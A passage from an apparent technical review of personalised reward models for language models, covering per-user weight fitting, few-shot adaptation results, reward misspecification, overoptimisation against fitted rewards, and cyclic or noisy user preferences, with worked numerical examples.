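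The propositions don't conflict with this, because they measure how well a sample represents the population's loss for models that can already predict for any user. A model with separate free weights for each person can't do that, since the training data don't determine a new person's weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore make fitting the weights part of the model. For each user, the model draws a fixed number of that user's comparisons, fits the weights to them and then predicts another choice. Proposition 2 applies to the features of such a model, but training it this way requires enough comparisons from each rater to fit the weights, and at least one more to test them.

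A sensible compromise is to recruit many raters and ask each for ten or more comparisons. In the table, increasing the number of comparisons per rater from one to ten raises the bound only from 0.007 to 0.012.

### How many comparisons a new user needs

To test adaptation, Barreto and colleagues simulated users whose tastes they knew. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and its share of words that also occur in the prompt. Each user liked or disliked each property. The model had no access to these properties and learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 training raters. The researchers then froze the features and fitted weights for 500 new users.

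| Comparisons from each new user | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model's accuracy was 62.6%, so personal weights made predictions worse for new users who had given five comparisons or fewer. This happens because many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes fit so few choices. Accuracy rises more steeply between five and ten comparisons than before or after, and the paper doesn't explain why. Real users may well need more than ten comparisons, because they sometimes choose inconsistently and these simulated users never did. Penalising departures from the population's average weights, as described earlier, should prevent much of the loss in accuracy when a user has given few comparisons.

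Accuracy for new users rose as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100, while accuracy for the training raters themselves fell. The first result agrees with the theory. However, the researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so the total number of labelled comparisons also grew. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of comparisons among raters. In another test, the training raters came from a population whose mix of tastes differed from the new users'. This hurt both models, but the pooled model much more than the personalised one.

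The small neural networks that did poorly in this study implemented a version of the method by Park and colleagues. The better one predicted only 55% of choices with ten comparisons per user and 57% with a hundred. This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because the researchers relearned the network together with the new users' weights. They reasoned that the method has to learn everyone's weights at once. That is true of the joint fit in Algorithm 1, but Algorithm 2 freezes the features, much as Barreto and colleagues do.

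Better predictions also led to better responses. For each test prompt, the researchers took up to 40 responses from two language models and selected the one that scored highest under the pooled reward and the one that scored highest under the user's fitted reward. With 30 comparisons per user, the simulated users preferred the personalised selection more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses.

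Another experiment used publicly available reward models as simulated users, so the preferences reflected those of real people, though only as group averages. The researchers held out one reward model at a time and kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. After 50 comparisons, the personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases.

### Starting weights learned from other users

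Three methods from 2026 aim to make better use of short histories. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learn the point from which a new user's fit should start. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives each user two weights on two shared reward functions. Training imitates the arrival of a new user:

1. Start from common weights and take one gradient step on a tenth of a training user's comparisons.
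2. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on that user's other comparisons.
3. Change the common weights and the shared reward functions to reduce this loss, giving more influence to users with high losses.

A new user's reward function also starts from the common weights and is updated for one step, or a few. The weights can't move far in so few steps, so a user with little data gets a reward function close to the population's.

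On PRISM, the method predicted 65.2% of unseen users' choices, against 64.2% for a pooled model and 63.1% for LoRe. On Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons from each unseen user, it reached 69.6%, against 67.8% for the pooled model. The method used newer embeddings for these results than most of the competing methods did. With the older embeddings, it scored 64.9% on PRISM and 69.0% on Reddit summaries, which reduces its advantage over the pooled model to 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points.

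Removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy on PRISM from 64.9% to 63.1%, but its benefit may not come from treating users differently. With one shared reward function, all users rank responses identically unless someone's weight becomes negative, and Cai and colleagues report only a slight improvement from using two functions instead of one.

The paper also reports 37.9% accuracy for the worst-served tenth of unseen users, compared with 36.1% without the learned starting point. Chance could explain much of this low score. If every user had nine test pairs and the model had a 65% chance of predicting each one correctly, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would still average about 37%.

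### A distribution for each user

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) represents each user by a normal distribution in a 64-dimensional space instead of a single point. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a distribution. The method multiplies these distributions together to get the user's distribution, so comparisons with a small variance have more influence. Each shared basis reward also has a distribution in the same space, and the user's shares depend on how close the user's distribution is to each basis reward's distribution.

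Training also makes predictions more cautious when the basis rewards disagree. If μ is the weighted mean of their reward gaps and s² is the weighted variance, the method replaces the gap μ by

μ/√(1 + πs²/8).

Suppose a user has equal shares of two basis rewards, whose gaps for a pair of responses are 3 and −1. The mean gap is 1 and the variance is 4, so the adjusted gap is 0.62, and the predicted probability that the user prefers the higher-scoring response falls from 73% to 65%. The adjustment never changes which response scores higher, so at test time it can improve the predicted probabilities but not the choice of response. It does affect what the model learns in training.

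With about ten comparisons per unseen user on PRISM, the method predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, against 60.2% for the pooled model and 60.8% for PAL, the best competing method. On PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, it reached 95.1% when tastes were most diverse, against 90.5% for the pooled model. All four competing personalised methods did worse than the pooled model in that setting. On PRISM, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the pooled model. On Reddit summaries with 150 training comparisons per user, this difference was slightly larger than the pooled model's.

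Lee and colleagues want the distribution to be wide both for users with little data and for users with varied tastes. Their formula handles the first case directly, since each added comparison narrows the distribution. But contradictory choices don't widen it unless the encoder, which processes one comparison at a time, happens to give each of them a large variance. For example, two comparisons with means of −2 and 2 and variances of 1 combine into a distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the same as if both means had been 0.

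### Borrowing from similar users

Barreto and colleagues also showed ten of a user's choices to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, and asked them to predict the next one. The models did no better than chance, perhaps because the simulated tastes concerned features such as the share of vowels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, train a language model for this task. The model reads three of the user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants from the current prompt, sets weighted criteria and scores each response against them.

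The method supplements a new user's short history with the preferences of similar users. To find them, it groups the descriptions of training users into 50 clusters, each with a typical profile called a prototype. It then assigns the new user to the nearest prototype and picks the most similar users from that cluster. The final score is the average of several scorings based on the user's own history plus the average of scorings based on the similar users' preferences.

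| Scorings from the user's own history | Scorings from similar users | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.7% |

A pooled model of the same size scored 63.3%. Most of the improvement over a single scoring comes from repeating the scoring with the user's own history. Using eight similar users scores 0.4 points higher than 32 repetitions and takes fewer scorings in total, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Similar users are a poor substitute for the user's own choices, and using too many makes the predictions worse.

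The number of past choices matters more. On Chatbot Arena data, accuracy was 59.8% with one choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The pooled model scored 67.2%, so here too personalisation lowered accuracy for users with only one or two past choices.

Zhang and colleagues separately tested their method for new users on LaMP-QA, a question-answering dataset they had not used in training. Each reward model ranked six language models by the quality of their answers. They compared this ranking with one based on scores from three language models, which judged how well each answer met the user's stated requirements. Two of these judges were also among the six models being ranked. The new method's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. With only six items to rank, the smallest possible change in the correlation is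 0.057. The new method's correlation was higher by that amount in two of the three categories and lower by that amount in the third, which is very weak evidence of an advantage.

The three methods' accuracy figures aren't comparable, because the papers use different base models and different selections from PRISM. Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover any of the methods, since none computes the new user's maximum-likelihood weights. The first two are easier to adopt for a developer who already has shared features, because they produce weights the developer can store and reuse. Lee and colleagues' method computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the comparisons, while P-GenRM has to generate a written evaluation every time it scores a response.

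## When a user's true reward lies outside the class

Fitting returns a reward function for every user, including users whose true reward function isn't in the class. With enough data, such a user gets the best-in-class reward, the member of the class that best fits their choices. The remaining error is the bias floor, and more data can't lower it. The fitted reward can be far from the user's true reward even when the floor is low, because the floor measures error only on the kinds of pairs that the developer showed the user.

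### What maximum likelihood converges to

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that maximum likelihood still converges to a well-defined limit when the model is wrong. Lecture notes from Stanford explain the limit with one identity. If the data come from a distribution g and the model offers the distributions f_θ, then

average of log f_θ = average of log g − KL(g ‖ f_θ),

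where both averages are over data from g, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average of log g doesn't depend on θ, so the θ that maximises the likelihood is the one that minimises the divergence. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts it in a review of White's book on the subject, one gives up on convergence to the truth and asks only for convergence to the best approximation.

For comparisons, the divergence between the user's true choice probability and the predicted one is averaged over pairs of responses, so the best approximation depends on which pairs the developer showed.

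Suppose a user's true reward is 2 × formality, but length is the only feature in the class, so the fitted reward is w × length. The two responses in every pair differ by one unit in each feature. In a share a of the pairs, the longer response is also the more formal one. The user picks the more formal response 88% of the time and therefore picks the longer one with probability

p = 0.88a + 0.12(1 − a).

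With unlimited data, the fitted weight is ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Pairs in which the longer response is more formal | User picks the longer response | Fitted weight on length | Bias floor (extra log loss per comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% | +1.42 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 19.5% | −1.42 | 0.13 |

The user is the same in all three rows and doesn't care about length, but the fitted reward favors long answers in the first row and short answers in the last. The bias floor is lowest in these two rows because length predicts formality well there. In the 90% row, the fitted reward correctly predicts 80% of the user's choices on new pairs of the same kind, not far below the 88% that the true reward would achieve. On pairs where the longer response is less formal, it is right only 12% of the time.

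*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a similar example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so no value of θ ranks all three correctly. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five for each of the other pairs, DPO gives the best response the lowest probability, 21%, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.895. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO raises the average reward.

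### How more data removes the protection

More comparisons narrow the uncertainty around the best-in-class reward, however far it is from the true reward. In the 90% row, the 95% confidence interval for the weight on length runs from −0.15 to 2.98 after ten comparisons, and from 1.26 to 1.57 after a thousand. Neither interval contains the true reward, because no weight on length is equivalent to a taste for formality.

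This affects the pessimistic policies described earlier, which maximise the worst case over a confidence set. Suppose the developer uses these intervals as the confidence set and considers a policy that adds one unit of length to each response and removes half a unit of formality. This policy would lower the user's true reward by 1. After ten comparisons, its worst case is −0.15, so the developer keeps the reference policy and the user is no worse off. After a thousand comparisons, its worst case is a gain of 1.26, so the developer adopts it and the user is worse off. The guarantee that a user does at least as well as under the reference policy assumes that the true reward is in the set. When data were scarce, the intervals just happened to be wide enough to protect the user anyway.

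White warns that standard statistical tests become invalid when the model is wrong. In this example, however, the usual standard error is correct, which makes the problem harder to notice. A Bradley–Terry model with a weight of 1.42 exactly describes how the user's choices depend on response length, so the failure shows up only when somebody also looks at formality.

### Too few shared directions

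A class can contain every relevant feature and still leave users out, because its rank is too low. Liu and colleagues analyse this case for low-rank updates with a shared factor. Put all users' true departures from the starting model side by side in one matrix, and let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be its singular values. Three quantities then describe how well rank k suits these users:

- ν = s_k²/N, the strength of the weakest direction that the class keeps
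- tail = s_(k+1)² + s_(k+2)² + …, the total squared variation that it drops
- bᵢ, the squared distance between user i's true departure and the closest rank-k approximation's version of it

The average of bᵢ over users is tail/N. Theorem 4.1 bounds the distance between the space spanned by the learned shared factor and the one spanned by the best shared factor. With M again standing for the bracketing number, the distance is at most a constant times

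√( log(M/δ)/(N × n × ν) + (1/ν) × √(tail/N) ).

Theorem 4.2 bounds user i's loss compared with a target policy by a constant times

√( log(M/δ)/(N × n × ν) + (k × d₂ + log(N/δ))/n + (1/ν) × √(tail/N) + bᵢ ).

The terms with n in the denominator shrink as users make more comparisons, as in the realizable guarantee. The other two terms are the bias floor. A corollary bounds the average loss over users with the same expression but without bᵢ, which can be dropped because its average is at most a constant times the other bias term when parameters are bounded. But the corollary doesn't show how the error is distributed across users.

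In an example with ten users, nine have weights of (2, 0) on length and formality, one has (0, 2), and the starting model has zero weights. The squared singular values are 36 and 4. With a rank of 1, ν is 3.6, the tail is 4 and the average bias is 4/10 = 0.4. The closest rank-1 approximation keeps length and drops formality, so the first nine users have no bias and the tenth has a bias of 4. The tenth user picks the more formal response 88% of the time, but their fitted reward has zero weights and predicts 50%.

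Maximum likelihood chooses the same direction if length and formality vary independently in the recorded pairs. If longer responses are usually more formal, the tenth user gets a positive weight on length, as in the previous example. More comparisons per user would not help, nor would more users in the same proportions. With 900 users of one kind and 100 of the other, the average bias is still 0.4, and it affects only the 100.

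Liu and colleagues derive a sample size from their theorem but write ε where the square root requires ε², the same error they make in summarizing Park and colleagues' result. Users therefore need ten times as many comparisons as stated to reach an average loss of 0.1 above the floor. The floor falls slowly as the class improves. With ν fixed, cutting the tail to a sixteenth of its size only halves the floor in the average bound.

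Raising the rank to 2 fixes this by making the tail and every bᵢ zero. The drawback under the same theorem is that ν falls from 3.6 to 0.4, because the weakest direction the model must learn is now the one that only a single user cares about. The table gives the total under the square root in Theorem 4.2, without constants and logarithms.

| Comparisons per user | Rank 1, each of the nine | Rank 1, the tenth user | Rank 2, everyone |
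|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 4.20 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 4.18 | 0.008 |

With ten comparisons each, the nine users have a better guarantee at rank 1, and enlarging the class to include the tenth user's reward would weaken it. The 0.18 that remains for them at rank 1 comes from how the proof bounds the error, since their rewards are in the class. The tenth user's 4.18 reflects a real failure, because that user's reward is outside the class.

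Sometimes a better starting model makes a higher rank unnecessary. If the ten users' comparisons come from the same pairs and the two features vary independently, a pooled model has weights of (1.71, 0.29). The nine users' weights differ from these by (0.29, −0.29), and the tenth user's by (−1.71, 1.71). Both differences are multiples of (1, −1), so a single direction fits everyone exactly. Changing the starting model saves at most one direction, and only if the users' weights lie close to a line that passes through the pooled weights.

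Now suppose the tenth user's weights are (−2, 0). Non-negative shares of one basis reward can't represent opposite tastes, so all ten users get the same reward. Nine users pick the longer response 88% of the time and the tenth picks it 12% of the time, so the arithmetic is the same as in the first table and the weight on length is 1.42. The model then predicts only 12% of the tenth user's choices correctly, compared with 50% for the user whose feature was missing. Signed weights fit all ten users with no extra direction, but they occasionally reverse a user's sign by accident, as described earlier.

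### Too few clusters

If a developer sorts users into K clusters, the bias comes from differences within clusters. Park and colleagues measure it by the label discrepancy between a user and their cluster. This is the largest difference, over all reward functions in the class, between a function's average log-likelihood on the user's choices and its average log-likelihood on the cluster's choices. With the Bradley–Terry model and the same pairs for everyone, it equals the largest possible size of

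average over pairs of (user's choice probability − cluster's choice probability) × reward gap.

It is zero for a user who chooses just as the cluster does. If D is the average discrepancy over users, Theorem 3.4 bounds the average loss by a constant times

κ × ( (k × K × log(n/k) + log(2K/δ))/n + D² + terms for learning the features )^(1/4).

More clusters raise the part with n in the denominator, which is the variance, and lower D, which is the bias.

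For the nine users with weights (2, 0) and the one with (0, 2), a single cluster has the pooled weights (1.71, 0.29). If the limit on weights is 2, the discrepancy is 0.11 for each of the nine and 0.97 for the tenth, averaging 0.19. Two clusters reduce the discrepancy to zero. Yet if we set the constants to one and δ to 5%, the bound is lower for one cluster than for two until each user has made about 280 comparisons. A developer who chose K by minimising this bound would leave the tenth user in the common cluster until then. On pairs where the longer response is less formal, the cluster's reward gives the longer response an 80% probability, but this user picks it 12% of the time.

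The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off but is a poor guide to choosing the number of clusters. Because of the fourth root, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons even with no bias, compared with four times as many for separate weights on shared features. The variance term also shrinks only as the number of comparisons per user grows, even though all members of a cluster help fit the same k weights. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to needing a bound that holds for every possible assignment of users to clusters.

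The same difficulty prevents the clustering algorithm from using pessimism. A confidence set would have to allow for every way of assigning users to clusters, which Park and colleagues consider too complicated to analyse, so their algorithm maximises the fitted reward instead. The theorem therefore has to assume that the data cover every policy well, whereas the guarantee for individual users needed coverage only of the target policy. Adding clusters reduces the bias, but the developer must train and maintain a policy for each one.

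### What optimisation does to the error

The harm to a user also depends on how strongly the developer optimises the policy against the fitted reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits a fitted reward into a true part and a spurious part:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s.

Here q is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is a feature that earned reward in the comparisons but has no value in itself, and α is the share of the reward that is correct. Standard training multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/τ). This favours responses with a high s as well as those with a high q, and the effect grows stronger as τ falls.

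His example has three responses and α = 0.6.

| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability q | Spurious score s | Fitted reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The fitted reward correctly ranks A above B, and these two responses make up 98% of what the starting model writes. It is wrong about C, which is rare. The starting model's average acceptability is 0.743, but as τ approaches zero, the policy converges to giving only C and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

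| τ | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.555 |

Moderate optimisation helps because it mostly shifts probability from B to A. Only strong optimisation makes C common. The average fitted reward rises throughout, from 0.55 to 0.64, so a developer who monitors only that number will not see when optimisation stops helping.

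Gans argues that when people's objectives differ, developers should often keep a broadly capable model and apply preferences afterwards, for example by generating several responses and selecting one. This is easier to undo, but selection is also a form of optimisation. If the chatbot returns the response with the highest fitted reward, average acceptability is 0.84 with four candidates and 0.62 with forty. A set of forty candidates includes C 55% of the time, and the chatbot always returns C when it is included.

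A mild trial doesn't even show whether strong optimisation will make a trait more or less common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) considers a trait that some responses have and others lack. Training makes the trait more common if the average of e^(r/τ) is higher among the responses that have it. Suppose every response with the trait has a reward of 1, while 99% of those without it have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. Under mild optimisation (τ = 1), the average is 2.7 with the trait and 1.2 without it, so the trait becomes more common. Under stronger optimisation (τ = 1/3), the averages are 20 and 82, so the trait becomes rarer, because the few responses with a reward of 3 dominate the second average.

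The effect on a user outside the class depends on whether the fitted reward puts weight on something else in place of the taste it can't represent. The tenth user in the rank-1 example has a fitted reward of zero, so optimisation leaves the starting model unchanged and the user loses only the benefit of personalisation. The user with a spurious weight of 1.42 on length fares worse. Each extra unit of length multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about four at τ = 1, and by nearly 290 at τ = 0.25.

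Optimisation also changes which responses the reward function scores. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which the policy moves towards responses where the reward model is less reliable, and the reward model's errors then shift the policy further. The paper's error bound has a separate term for this shift in responses. In the length example, the loop begins when the policy starts to write long, informal answers, which were rare in the comparisons.

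If the developer keeps collecting data while serving users, misspecification adds regret in every round. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves a regret bound with an additional term of η × H³ × T × ζ², where ζ measures how far the class is from the truth, T is the number of rounds, H is the number of steps in each round, and η corresponds to 1/τ. For a chatbot that gives one response per round, H is 1 and the term grows by ζ²/τ each round. The term is zero when the class contains the truth. Kang's theorem, which assumes realizability, gives a bound on total regret that stops growing, whereas the bound under misspecification grows for as long as the service runs.

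A larger τ limits the damage, and Gans recommends it when the reward may be wrong, but it weakens personalisation for users whose rewards the developer has learned correctly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the distance penalty a last resort because it restricts how far the policy can move without making the reward more accurate. It adds that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. If a user's reward depends on a missing feature, the developer must first notice that something is missing and then change the reward itself.

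### Detecting a missing feature

Roboticists met this problem before developers of chatbots did. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied a robot arm that learns from a person how to move cups from a shelf to a table. The robot knows three features: how efficient a movement is, how close the cup stays to the table and how far it stays from a laptop. It assumes that the probability of a demonstrated movement is proportional to

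e^(−β × cost),

where the cost is a weighted sum of the features and β measures how closely the person's movements follow that cost. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β and the weights together, and they interpret β as the robot's confidence that it understands the person. They restrict the weights to a length of 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave every probability unchanged.

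Three demonstrations illustrate the method. From a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and the highest available β. From a real person's less exact demonstration of the same thing, it inferred the right weights and a somewhat lower β. The third demonstration, also simulated, kept the cup away from the person's body, but none of the features measured distance from the body. The robot then assigned about equal probability to all weights, and only at the lowest values of β.

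The robot raises a flag if β is probably below some threshold for every possible list of weights. It can then ask the person what they meant, ignore the input, or keep minimising the expected cost under its updated beliefs. When β is zero, the updated beliefs equal the ones it started with, so the third option has the same effect as ignoring the input.

In a linear reward model, β corresponds to the magnitude of a user's weight vector. The method would therefore catch the user who likes formality when length and formality agree in 50% of pairs, because the fitted weight is zero. When they agree in 90% of pairs, the fitted reward is misleading rather than merely useless, but the method would miss the user. The fitted weight is then 1.42, which is also what the developer would find for a slightly inconsistent user who really likes long answers.

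Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain a person's input fairly well and attribute the rest to noise, even when the person wants something outside the class. They expect this to happen more often with more expressive classes, and the only solution they see is much more input, and more varied input. Their experiments cover only movement tasks with a few features. A reward model with thousands of weights for one user can fit almost any fifteen choices, so a low β would rarely appear.

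A low β can also mean that the user is simply indifferent. Repeating questions can help distinguish these explanations. If the two answers are independent, the user who likes formality gives the same answer twice 79% of the time, while an indifferent user does so 50% of the time. Repetition also helps in the misleading case, where a length-only model with a weight of 1.42 predicts 69% agreement. Telling 79% from 69% takes about 76 repeated pairs, which is too many for one person, but a developer could pool pairs from many users to learn whether true rewards lie outside the class.

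If the developer already suspects that formality matters to the user, a few pairs in which the longer response is less formal are enough to test this. The length-only model predicts that the user will choose the longer response in 80% of such pairs. The user who likes formality has an 89% probability of choosing it at most once in five pairs. Under the length-only model, that probability is below 1%.

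White's paper includes general tests for misspecification, which don't require such a suspicion. They compare two estimates of a fit's precision that agree when the model is correct. In the length example the two estimates also agree, because the model is correct when only length is observed, so these tests would not detect any misspecification.

### Adding the feature or falling back

Once the developer knows that formality is missing, they can add it to the class so that the class contains the user's true reward. Fitting the larger class takes more data, particularly if length and formality usually agree. When they agree in 90% of pairs, the developer needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same precision as when they vary independently. With 50 comparisons, the standard error of each weight is about 0.73 instead of 0.44. New pairs in which the features conflict therefore improve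 precision more than additional pairs of the old kind. If ψ takes its input from a pretrained model's fixed features and these don't measure formality, the developer has to retrain part of that model or supply the feature by hand.

Until then, the developer needs a fallback, and the pooled reward is the natural candidate. For users with only a handful of comparisons, it often predicts better than personal weights do. It is less suitable for someone whose tastes are known to differ from everyone else's. The tenth user, with weights (0, 2), would get the pooled weights (1.71, 0.29), which push strongly towards length and only weakly towards formality. Suppose half of the starting model's responses are long and half are formal, but only 30% of the long ones are formal. At τ = 1, optimising the pooled reward reduces the share of formal responses from 50% to 43%, which leaves this user worse off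 than if no reward were used.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study robots that are wrong about which options a person considered. This error in the choice model can lead a robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. The paper suggests that a robot should return to a safe baseline policy when it observes a choice that is impossible under its model. No choice is impossible under the Bradley–Terry model, so a chatbot's developer would have to set a threshold for how badly a user's choices may fit. The developer could sensibly use the starting model as the baseline for users whose choices fit worse than that, unless the pooled reward predicts held-out choices, including some between responses as unusual as those the optimised policy would write.

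## When no reward function reproduces a user's choices

When no reward function reproduces a user's choices through the Bradley–Terry model, the bias floor stays above zero even if the class contains every possible reward function. A developer therefore can't eliminate it by adding a missing feature or raising the rank.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a user sees three responses to the same prompt and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. No three rewards can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If the developer shows each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is about 0.08 nats per comparison higher than if it predicted the true probabilities, and collecting more comparisons won't close this gap.

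*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. Let A be the shortest and least accurate response, C the longest and most accurate, and B in between on both. A user who picks the shorter response unless the other is much more accurate will choose A over B and B over C because they are shorter, then C over A because it is much more accurate.

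The fit can look perfect if the developer leaves out a pair. With data only on A versus B and B versus C, a fitted reward gap of 0.85 for each pair reproduces every recorded choice rate. The model then predicts that the user will pick A over C 84% of the time, but the user does so 30% of the time.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact condition for a reward function to exist. The condition uses the log-odds of each pair, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first response over the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two responses' rewards, and these differences sum to zero around any loop. A reward function therefore reproduces the choices if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses. For this user they sum to 3 × 0.85, or about 2.5.

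### Random answers

A user can also violate this condition without circular preferences. Suppose a user follows the Bradley–Terry model 90% of the time and answers at random otherwise. The probability of picking the better response is then 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap), which never exceeds 95%. The table shows the gap that a developer who assumes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would infer for each true gap, given unlimited data on that pair alone.

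| True gap | User picks the better response | Fitted gap | Fitted gap ÷ true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 93% | 2.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 94% | 2.82 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 95% | 2.94 | 0.29 |

The developer can't get the right policy by lowering τ, because large gaps shrink by a larger factor than small ones. The policy depends only on reward/τ, so lowering τ would work only if every gap shrank by the same factor. The fitted gaps are also inconsistent with each other. A gap of 4 followed by a gap of 1 should equal a gap of 5, but their fitted values, 2.65 and 0.89, sum to 3.54, while the table gives 2.82 for a gap of 5.

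This can reverse a ranking. Suppose four responses have true rewards of 10, 8, 4 and 0, and the developer compares the first with the last, the second with the third, and the third with the last. The first response gets a fitted reward of 2.94 relative to the last. The second gets about 5.3, because the two comparisons linking it to the last add 2.65 each. The model therefore predicts that the user will pick the first response over the second 9% of the time, when the true figure is 84%.

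A developer who knew that 10% of answers were random could use 0.05 + 0.9 × σ(gap) as the link between rewards and choices, and would recover the true gaps. The guarantee by Park and colleagues allows such a link if it is known. But the rate of random answers probably differs between users, and one user's data provide little information about it.

### Moods and contexts that the data don't record

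A user's tastes can also vary with mood. Suppose a user has three equally common moods and ranks three responses A > B > C in the first, B > C > A in the second and C > A > B in the third. Across all moods, this user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to three people with one ranking each. Xing found a cyclic component larger than sampling noise in human votes from Chatbot Arena. Those votes came from many people, so they don't show that any individual has cyclic preferences.

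Moods can't explain every cycle. A single ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so under any mixture of moods the three probabilities sum to at most 2. In the 70% cycle, they sum to 2.1. Something about the pair must therefore affect that user's choices, unless the pair on the screen changes the user's mood.

If a user's choices depend on mood or context, the user does have a reward function, but it takes an input that the developer didn't record. Adding a note to the prompt about whether the user was on a phone or at a desk could restore realizability. Fitting separate weights for each context would leave fewer comparisons for fitting each set.

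Asking the same question again can reveal moods if the developer waits long enough. The user with three moods always repeats an answer within one sitting, but does so only 56% of the time when asked again weeks later. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a theorem that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Moods are hidden types within one person, so asking this user to rank all three responses in one sitting would also reveal the three orders directly.

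### Which errors leave the reward usable

Skalse and Abate (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) work out which mistakes about a person's behaviour a reward learner can tolerate. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a policy, which here is the probability that a person takes each action in each situation. A common assumption is that these probabilities are proportional to e^(β × value of the action). For a single choice between two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards multiplied by β.

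They prove two results about a learner that makes this assumption and has unlimited data:

- The inferred reward has the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often.
- The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly if and only if the only mistake is the value of β, which may differ from one reward function to another.

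Random answering shows why the second condition is so strict. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 5, 1 and 0, and the developer estimates the A–B and B–C gaps, which are really 4 and 1, from the user's choices on those two pairs. A policy that gives A 22% of the time and C otherwise has an average reward of 1.1, so it is better than always giving B. But under the fitted rewards it scores 0.78 and B scores 0.89. A still has the highest fitted reward, but a developer who can't always produce A might choose the worse policy of always giving B.

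The reassurance in the first result doesn't carry over to comparisons, though the warning in the second does. In the setting of Skalse and Abate, any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward function, and their definition of robustness excludes data that the assumed model rules out. With comparisons, one reward for A has to account for A's record against both B and C, and often no reward can.

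Xing gives an example in which the user picks the better response in every pair more often than not, yet the fitted rewards rank the responses in the wrong order. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. In each pair, the log-odds are the true reward gap multiplied by the user's attention to it. Attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, perhaps because C has an obvious fault that B lacks, while A's advantages are noticeable only on careful reading. The user picks A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. If the developer shows all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B ranks first because it wins 64% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%.

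A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far the inferred reward is from the true one, not only whether the two are equivalent. It shows that for any continuous model of behaviour, two reward functions can rank policies very differently and still produce almost the same behaviour, so a tiny error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The same problem arises when learning a reward from a user's choices. If the reward gap between two responses is 0.02, the user picks the better one 50.5% of the time, and an error of one percentage point reverses the ranking. This usually does little harm, because the user hardly cares which response is chosen. But Xing points out that the rate can also be near 50% because the user failed to notice a large difference.

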